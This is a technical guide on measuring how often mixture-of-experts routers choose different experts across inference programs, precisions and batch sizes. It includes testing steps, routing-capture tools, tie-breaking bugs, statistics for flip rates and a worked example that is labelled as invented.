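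Most of these extra flips didn't occur at near-ties. With fp32 or fp16, the reference scores of the eighth and ninth experts were nearly tied in only 20% of the first layer's flips. The model has no earlier router, so earlier flips can't explain the other 80%. Those flips suggest a larger disturbance of the router's input, which is consistent with the larger errors in the output logits. Flips at wide margins are therefore not always a sign of a cascade.

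With native bf16, most flips in the last layers were probably inherited. The first layer's flip rate of 0.5% includes the effect of rounding in its attention, so its local flip rate is at most 0.5%. If the local rate is similar in the last three layers, about 97% of the flips there came from differences in the routers' inputs. Layer-input replay would test whether the local rates are similar.

The flip rate also rose faster than it would if each layer simply added an error of the same size. Equal errors from the 16 layers would make the last router's error 16 times the first's if they all pointed the same way, and four times if their directions were unrelated. The flip rate rose at least 30-fold, so the layers must amplify the errors, add larger ones later on, or have smaller margins near the end. The first layer's error may also be unusually small, since that layer starts from identical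 token vectors.

The increase was smaller between SGLang and Megatron. Ma and colleagues found that the difference was about 11 times as large at layer 36 of Qwen3-30B-A3B as at layer 0. If each layer added an error of the same size, the difference would grow by a factor of between 6 and 37, depending on the errors' directions, so the result can be explained without later layers amplifying earlier errors.

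The difference then dropped in the last few layers, perhaps because the margins there are wider or the hidden state has a larger norm. *miniTE* likewise found that the divergence between programs didn't rise steadily with depth. A flip rate measured at one layer therefore can't be used as an estimate for the whole model.

### Why flips fall on the same tokens

Ma and colleagues found that 94% of tokens had a flip in at least one layer, which leaves 6% without any. If flips were independent across the 48 layers, a flip rate of 10% would leave 0.9⁴⁸, or 0.6%, of tokens without a flip. The measured share is almost ten times as high. Independent flips would produce the measured 94% only if the flip rate were 5.7%, because 0.943⁴⁸ is about 0.06.

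The gap is too large to come from rounding the 10%. Even a flip rate of 8% would give an any-layer rate of 98%.

Different flip rates in different layers can't explain it either, because they raise the any-layer rate. If half the layers have a flip rate of 2% and the other half 18%, the average is still 10%, but the chance of no flip in any layer is 0.98²⁴ × 0.82²⁴, or 0.53%, compared with 0.64% when all layers have the same rate. In general, if flips in different layers are independent, the chance of no flip for a given average rate is highest when all layers have the same rate.

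Flips must therefore cluster within tokens, which could happen in two ways:

- Some tokens may be more prone to flips than others. If half of the tokens had a flip rate of 4.3% in every layer and the other half 15.7%, the average would be 10% and the any-layer rate 94%.
- One flip may make others more likely. The same two figures would result if every token had a 5.7% chance of a flip in each layer until its first one, and a 12% chance in each layer after that.

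A second comparison of two engines shows the same clustering. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recorded the routes of a model that picks four experts at each of 24 layers. The engines' expert sets differed in an average of 3.69 layers per token, a flip rate of 15%. If flips were independent across layers, 1.8% of tokens would have the same sets in all 24 layers, but the measured share was 8.0%. If the first flip alone caused the clustering, the chance of a flip at each layer would rise from 10% before the first flip to 19% after it, roughly doubling as in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

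The any-layer rate can't show which explanation is right. The high number of differences on digits suggests that tokens do differ, but earlier flips may have caused some of those differences. Forcing the reference's expert sets and recording where the router would have chosen differently would separate the two explanations. If these would-be flips still clustered, earlier flips could not be the only cause.

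Tokens with more flips had larger changes in their output logits. In the 24-layer model, the standard deviation of the change was 0.240 for tokens with no flips and 0.457 for those with flips in at least seven layers. The share of logits that moved by more than 0.5 rose from 4.5% to 18.5%. The pattern held when counting only flips with margins above 0.001.

This doesn't prove that the flips caused the larger changes. A token with large rounding errors should have more flips and larger changes in its logits even if the flips had no effect. Tokens with no flips still had a value of 0.240, so much of the disturbance can arise without any change of experts on the token itself, although flips on earlier tokens may have contributed through attention.

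### Route changes at different depths

Yoon and colleagues repeated their test of alternative expert sets at two earlier layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They changed one token's route at one layer and ran the remaining layers normally, so the change could affect routing in later layers.

The next table shows the results for the most uncertain tokens, where the alternative routes gave the correct next token an average probability of at most 50%.

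| Layer | Probability with the normal route | Probability with the best route | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.9% | 48.3% | 11.4 points |
| 24 | 37.0% | 49.8% | 12.8 points |
| 47 | 40.2% | 60.6% | 20.4 points |

The gap was largest at the last layer. Yoon and colleagues note that an error there feeds directly into the prediction, and no later router can correct it. On tokens where the alternatives averaged more than 90%, the gap was at most 0.4 points at all three depths.

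The results suggest that later layers don't strongly amplify every route change, at least for the next token. If they did, a change at layer 0 should have the largest effect. A cascade of flips could still occur, because the effects of many flips on the output can partly cancel out. The gaps are also probably larger than the effect of a typical swap at the cut-off.

The test also leaves out effects on later tokens. A change at layer 0 alters the keys and values that later tokens read in the other 47 layers, while a change at layer 47 alters none.

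## Testing a rewritten forward pass against its reference

A rewritten forward pass may choose different experts from the original program. A test should show how often it does so and whether the cause is rounding or a bug. It takes six steps:

1. Load the same weights into both programs and fix the token sequences.
2. Record the expert sets and selection scores in both.
3. Run the reference stack several times, with the same batches and with different ones, and count the flips between its own runs.
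4. Give each router in the test stack the same input that the reference's router received, and count the flips.
5. Run the test stack freely on the same tokens.
6. Sort the flips by router margin and compare them with those from step 3.

The free run comes late because its flips could have several causes, including wrong weights, the reference's own variation and a faulty router. The earlier steps check these one at a time.

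NVIDIA's *Add New Models* guide for its training library NeMo RL lists incomplete or badly converted weights among the causes of disagreement between programs. Wrongly ordered weights usually produce very bad text. But a program that only numbers the experts differently can produce the right text and report the wrong experts, so the researcher should compare the router rows and expert matrices with the original file. Saving token IDs is also safer than saving text, because two programs may split the same text differently or add different start tokens.

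### Tools that record routes

Serving engines can return the chosen experts, but not the scores needed to compute a margin:

| Tool | Setting | What it returns | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | enable_return_routed_experts | Expert indices | 0.14.0 or later |
| SGLang | return_routed_experts | Expert indices | Available by May 2026 |
| Hugging Face Transformers | output_router_logits | Router logits | Documented for 5.0.0rc2 |

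SWIFT's *Router Replay (R2/R3)*, the documentation of another training library, gives the minimum version for vLLM. A change under review on GitHub in May 2026 refers to the SGLang setting. Hugging Face's *Qwen3MoE* includes the Transformers setting, which is off by default. If the returned values for a token are all positive and add up to 1, they are probabilities, and the researcher has to take their logarithms before computing a margin in nats. If the router has a selection bias, the researcher also has to add it at the right point.

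vLLM's documentation describes two layouts for these data. In vLLM's *Routed Experts Replay*, the prompt has one array and the generated tokens have another. The program in vLLM's *Routed Experts E2E* instead expects a single array, with one row fewer than the total number of tokens. The last generated token has no row because the model never processes it. A researcher who overlooks this may compare each token with its neighbour.

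Some rows may also be missing. When vLLM reuses stored attention vectors for the start of a text, it marks those positions with −1. If it interrupts a request and resumes it later, it discards the routes recorded so far. vLLM also occasionally left out rows when it both reused stored vectors and split prompts into chunks, so NVIDIA provides a script that counts the rows. The researcher should exclude missing rows and report how many there were, since counting them as flips would inflate the flip rate.

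The comparison also has to use sets of expert indices. The repeatability check in vLLM's example program adds up all the expert indices for a token, over all layers, and compares the totals. Replacing experts 2 and 7 with experts 3 and 6 leaves the total unchanged, so the check would miss it. After the first mismatch in a text, the check also counts every remaining token as a mismatch. One detected flip at the seventh token of a 60-token text would give a mismatch rate of 90%, so the program's 5% limit is not a limit on the flip rate.

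To get scores from a serving engine, the researcher usually has to add a hook or change the code, which can affect the result. vLLM normally records GPU operations and replays them, and its developers found that hooks could then return old data. Turning off both the replay and the compiler avoids this problem but changes the arithmetic. In an example from NVIDIA, 96 of 515 log probabilities differed between the two modes by more than the tolerance. With only the compiler off, all 515 agreed within the tolerance.

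A practical solution is to record only the indices in the engine's normal mode, then record indices and scores in the slower mode. If the expert sets from the two modes rarely differ, the scores can be used for both modes.

### Running the reference against itself

If the reference selects different experts when its batch size changes, the researcher can't expect the test stack to match every run. The researcher therefore needs to know how often the reference's expert selections differ between its own runs.

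Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran each text twice on its own and found no changes in the most probable token. They then ran the same texts in batches. The next table shows how often batching changed the gap between the top two output scores in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small dense model running in bf16 on an NVIDIA L4 GPU.

| Tokens per text | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 |
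|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 53.8% | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| 320 | 54.1% | 54.3% | 0% |
| 384 | 53.5% | 54.3% | 0% |
| 512 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At some matrix shapes, the batched run apparently added the numbers in the same order as the single run. Someone who tested only 512-token texts would conclude that batch size has no effect on this model. The shapes where this happens depend on the model, GPU and library, so a test should cover the text lengths and batch sizes of the planned experiment. NVIDIA recommends lengths of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens and batch sizes of 1, 8 and 32.

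How often outputs differ also depends on numerical precision. In a test of the base version of the model, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed the most probable token at 320 of 32,640 positions in bf16, 45 in fp16 and none in fp32.

In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) judged changes to vLLM's settings against the reference's own variation. A dense 4-billion-parameter model answered 3,380 questions, and a program marked each answer right or wrong. The next table shows how many marks changed.

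| Comparison | Marks changed |
|---|---|
| Same settings, same order of questions | 1.38% |
| Same settings, different order | 1.72% |
| Seven settings that are exact in theory | 1.47–1.78% |
| 8-bit attention cache | 3.36% |

None of the seven settings, which included reusing stored attention vectors and splitting prompts into chunks, changed significantly more marks than reordering the questions did. The 8-bit cache changed about twice as many, although accuracy stayed almost the same. Compared with one of the reference runs, it made 63 wrong answers right and 61 right answers wrong.

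A single repeat is a poor baseline. Among Rane's three runs with the same settings and order, one pair disagreed on 25 questions and another on 62. When the first pair was the baseline, the remaining run failed the test, even though nothing had changed. Rane recommends at least three reference runs, with some in a different order.

With batch-invariant kernels, all the reference runs and the runs with the seven settings produced identical text. The 8-bit cache still changed 3.91% of marks. These kernels simplify a test because any remaining difference comes from the change under study. But a researcher who wants to know the routes in normal use also has to test with the normal kernels.

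Rane's percentages aren't flip rates, because the model generated its answers freely and one changed token could alter all the text that followed. The same design with teacher forcing gives a baseline for expert sets.

### Identical inputs and impossible flips

Step 4 uses layer-input replay, which gives both routers the same vector. Before relying on it, the researcher should feed a program its own saved values and check that nothing changes. Gu did a similar check of route replay in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B and required the change in loss to be exactly zero.

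With a single cut-off, score differences of at most e can't change the expert set if the margin is above 2e. If the scores differ by at most 0.002 nats but the set changes at a margin of 0.050 nats, rounding can't explain the flip. Either the programs rank something other than the recorded scores, or the records are wrong.

To find the faulty program, the researcher can rank each program's recorded scores and compare the top k with the experts that program selected. If they differ and no tie explains the difference, the recorded scores either aren't the ones the program ranked or belong to another token.

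A missing bias can pass the 2e check. If the test stack omits a bias of 0.03 for one expert, and the researcher records the scores after the step that should have added it, that expert's scores differ by about 0.03. Any resulting flips then look consistent with the recorded differences. For scores between 0.5 and 1, however, 0.03 is almost eight bf16 steps, far more than one rounding would cause. The researcher therefore has to check the size of e as well as the flips.

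| Pattern in the records | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Flips occur only at exact ties | Different tie-breaking rules |
| One expert's score is off by the same amount on every token | A missing or wrong bias |
| Expert sets don't match the top of their own scores | Scores saved before the bias or group step |
| Sets agree after shifting one record by a row | An off-by-one error |
| Sets agree after renumbering the experts | Weights loaded in a different order |
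| Expert 0 fills all eight places | An empty row |

The factor of two in the 2e condition accounts for errors in two scores. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty apply it to the measured change in the gap, which already combines both errors. Their threshold is therefore twice as large as necessary for two competing options.

### Tie-breaking in two Rust routers

Two Rust programs show how a test can miss an error in a router. One of them, moeflux, is partly a rewrite of a C program. Its developer expects the softmax results of the two versions to differ by fewer than ten ULPs, because Apple's compiler uses a different version of the exponential function for the C code. The test requires both versions to select the same experts, in any order, and allows a small difference in the gating weights.

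According to comments in the code, the rounding errors are so much smaller than the gaps between experts that the sets match exactly. This should be true of nearly all decisions. An error of nine ULPs in fp32 changes a probability by about one part in a million, so two experts could change places only if their margin were below about 0.000002 nats. If margins follow an exponential distribution with a median of 0.06 nats, about one decision in 40,000 is that close. A model with 48 routers would make one such decision about every 830 tokens, on average.

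Ties are a bigger problem. Suppose experts 0, 1 and 2 have scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, and the router picks two. moeflux goes through the list in order and first keeps experts 0 and 1. When it reaches expert 2, it replaces the lowest-scoring expert it has kept. Experts 0 and 1 are tied, so it replaces the one in the first slot, expert 0, and ends up with experts 1 and 2. According to a comment in the code, the earlier index wins a tie, but this is true only for some orders of the scores.

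ferrum_models searches the whole list for the highest score, removes that expert and searches again. It picks expert 2 and then expert 0, so the smaller index always wins. The two programs therefore choose different sets from identical scores, even though their developers describe the same rule.

The tests in ferrum_models wouldn't find this. They run two functions on random scores and require them to choose the same experts, with gating weights that agree within 0.000001. But one function now calls the other, so the tests compare the code with itself. Random fp32 scores also rarely tie, so even two separate functions with different tie-breaking rules would probably pass.

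moeflux includes a better test for routers with biases and groups, because the developer worked out the expected answer by hand. The correct choice is experts 5 and 7. A router that ignored the groups would choose experts 0 and 5, so the test detects a missing group step. But a router that ignored the biases would still choose 5 and 7. The gating weights would also be correct, because they come from the unbiased scores. To detect a missing bias, the example needs two experts whose order the bias reverses.

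### The free run, sorted by margin

In the free run, a flip at a wide margin does not prove there is a bug, because an earlier flip may have caused it. Imposing the reference's expert sets, as in the previous section, shows whether an earlier flip was the cause. Megatron can load these sets from a file, as NVIDIA's *Design Document* describes, and Transformers' *MoE routing capture and replay recipe* gives a method for Hugging Face models.

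When the disturbance is small, the changes should occur at small margins. In an fp16 test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, running texts in batches of 32 changed the most probable token at 62 of 32,640 positions. All 62 had gaps below 0.05 nats, compared with only 4.3% of all positions.

Rane found that small margins predicted changes in an answer's mark under the seven settings, with an AUC of 0.89. For 8-bit weights and caches, which disturb the model more, the AUC was 0.78. But answer length predicted the changes under the seven settings almost as well, with an AUC of 0.88, because a long answer has more chances to change. Counting flips per routing decision removes most of this effect of length.

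The researcher should use the same margin bins for the free run and for the comparison of the reference with itself at a different batch size, with exact ties in a separate bin. If the test stack has many more flips at wide margins than the reference has against itself, it causes a larger disturbance than a change of batch size does.

Comparing only the output probabilities can miss differences in expert choice. NVIDIA averages the factor by which two programs' probabilities differ and investigates values above 1.05. The KL divergence that Ma and colleagues measured between SGLang and Megatron corresponds to a factor of about 1.046 if the changes in log probability are Gaussian. The two engines would probably pass NVIDIA's test, even though they choose different experts in about 10% of routing decisions.

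### How many decisions a test needs

Because flips cluster within a text, the researcher should resample whole texts to estimate the uncertainty in the flip rate. With 400 texts, the researcher draws 400 at random, allowing repeats, computes the flip rate, and repeats this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting rates gives a 95% confidence interval. Gu resampled whole sequences this way, as did Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty.

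Even a tiny correlation has a large effect. If a text has N decisions and any two have a correlation of r, the variance of the flip rate is

1 + (N − 1) × r

times as large as for independent decisions. A 1,000-token text has 48,000 decisions in a model with 48 routers, so a correlation of just 0.0001 makes the variance 5.8 times as large. The next table shows how many decisions it takes to estimate a flip rate of 0.1%. The correlation is an assumption.

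| Width of the 95% interval | Independent decisions | Correlation of 0.0001 | 1,000-token texts, with correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05–0.15% | 15,000 | 89,000 | 2 |
| 0.08–0.12% | 96,000 | 560,000 | 12 |
| 0.09–0.11% | 384,000 | 2,200,000 | 46 |

A dozen texts are too few for reliable resampling and may all be similar in kind. Many short texts usually give a better estimate than a few long ones with the same total number of tokens. Measuring a flip rate of 0.01%, which is plausible at wide margins, takes about ten times as many routing decisions as measuring a rate of 0.1% with the same relative precision.

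If there are no flips, resampling gives an interval from zero to zero, because every draw contains only zeros. A more useful upper limit is 3/n, which is the approximate 95% limit when an event doesn't occur in n independent trials. For Rane's 3,380 questions, this is 0.09%. For routes, n should be the number of texts, and the limit applies to the share of texts with any flip.

### A worked example

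All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher rewrites the forward pass of a model with 24 routers, each picking 8 of 64 experts. The test uses 400 texts averaging 250 tokens, which gives 100,000 tokens and 2.4 million routing decisions. The router scores are in bf16, with steps of 1/64 nat near the cut-off. Before starting, the researcher decides that the rewrite may disagree with the reference at most 0.05 percentage points more often than the reference disagrees with itself.

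The reference chooses the same experts when it reruns the same batches, but not always when the batch size changes. Pairwise comparisons of batch sizes 1, 8 and 32 give 1,900, 2,700 and 2,600 flips, an average of 2,400, or a rate of 0.10%.

On identical inputs, the test stack has 203,324 flips, or 8.5%:

| Margin in the reference | Flips |
|---|---|
| Exactly zero | 203,000 |
| Above zero, up to 2e | 300 |
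| Above 2e | 24 |

The 203,000 flips at exact ties show that the test stack picks the higher index in a tie, while the reference picks the lower one. The 24 flips above 2e all come from one token, with one flip in each layer. The serving engine had left out that token's row, and the token's recorded sets contain only expert 0. After the researcher changes the tie-breaking rule and excludes the token, 480 flips (0.02%) remain, none above 2e.

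The free run has 2,880 flips, or 0.12%. The next table compares it with the average for the reference against itself.

| Margin in the reference | Decisions | Reference against itself | Test against reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly zero | 204,000 | 1,500 (0.74%) | 1,780 (0.87%) |
| One bf16 step | 362,000 | 800 (0.22%) | 970 (0.27%) |
| Two or more steps | 1,834,000 | 100 (0.005%) | 130 (0.007%) |

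The excess is 0.02 percentage points. Resampling the 400 texts gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.04 points. This is below the researcher's preset threshold of 0.05 points, so the test stack passes. Rane used the same kind of rule, with a third verdict for unclear cases. If the threshold had been 0.03 points, the estimate would be below it but the upper limit would be above it. The verdict would then be "inconclusive", and the researcher would need more texts.

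### What to report

The next table shows a report for the invented example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and weights | 24 routers, 8 of 64 experts, identical weight files |
| Programs | Names, versions and kernel settings of both |
| Hardware | One GPU of the same type for both |
| Precision | bf16 weights and router scores |
| Text | 400 texts of 100 to 400 tokens, prose and code, teacher forcing |
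| Batch sizes | 1, 8 and 32 for the reference, 8 for the test stack |
| Tie-breaking | Lower index in both |
| Missing data | One token excluded |
| Flip rate on identical inputs | 0.02%, none above 2e |
| Reference against itself | 0% with the same batches, 0.10% with other batch sizes |
| Flip rate in the free run | 0.12%, with the counts by margin |
| Excess | 0.02 points, upper limit 0.04 |
| Tokens with a flip in any layer | 2.0% |

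Given these results, the routing variables are accurate enough for comparing how often experts run. If an expert runs on 9% of tokens in code and 6% in prose, flips in 0.12% of decisions can't explain the difference unless that layer's flip rate is far above the average.

Claims about single tokens need more care. If a token's route at one layer was an exact tie, the chance that the reference chose a different set of experts is about 0.9%. With a margin of two or more steps, the chance is about 0.007%. A claim about a token's whole route through the 24 layers has a 2.0% chance of being wrong in at least one layer.

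The flip rate doesn't measure whether the gating weights and expert outputs are correct, so the researcher has to compare those separately on identical inputs. The result also applies only to the text lengths and hardware in the table. To study 2,000-token texts, the researcher would have to repeat steps 3 to 6 at that length.
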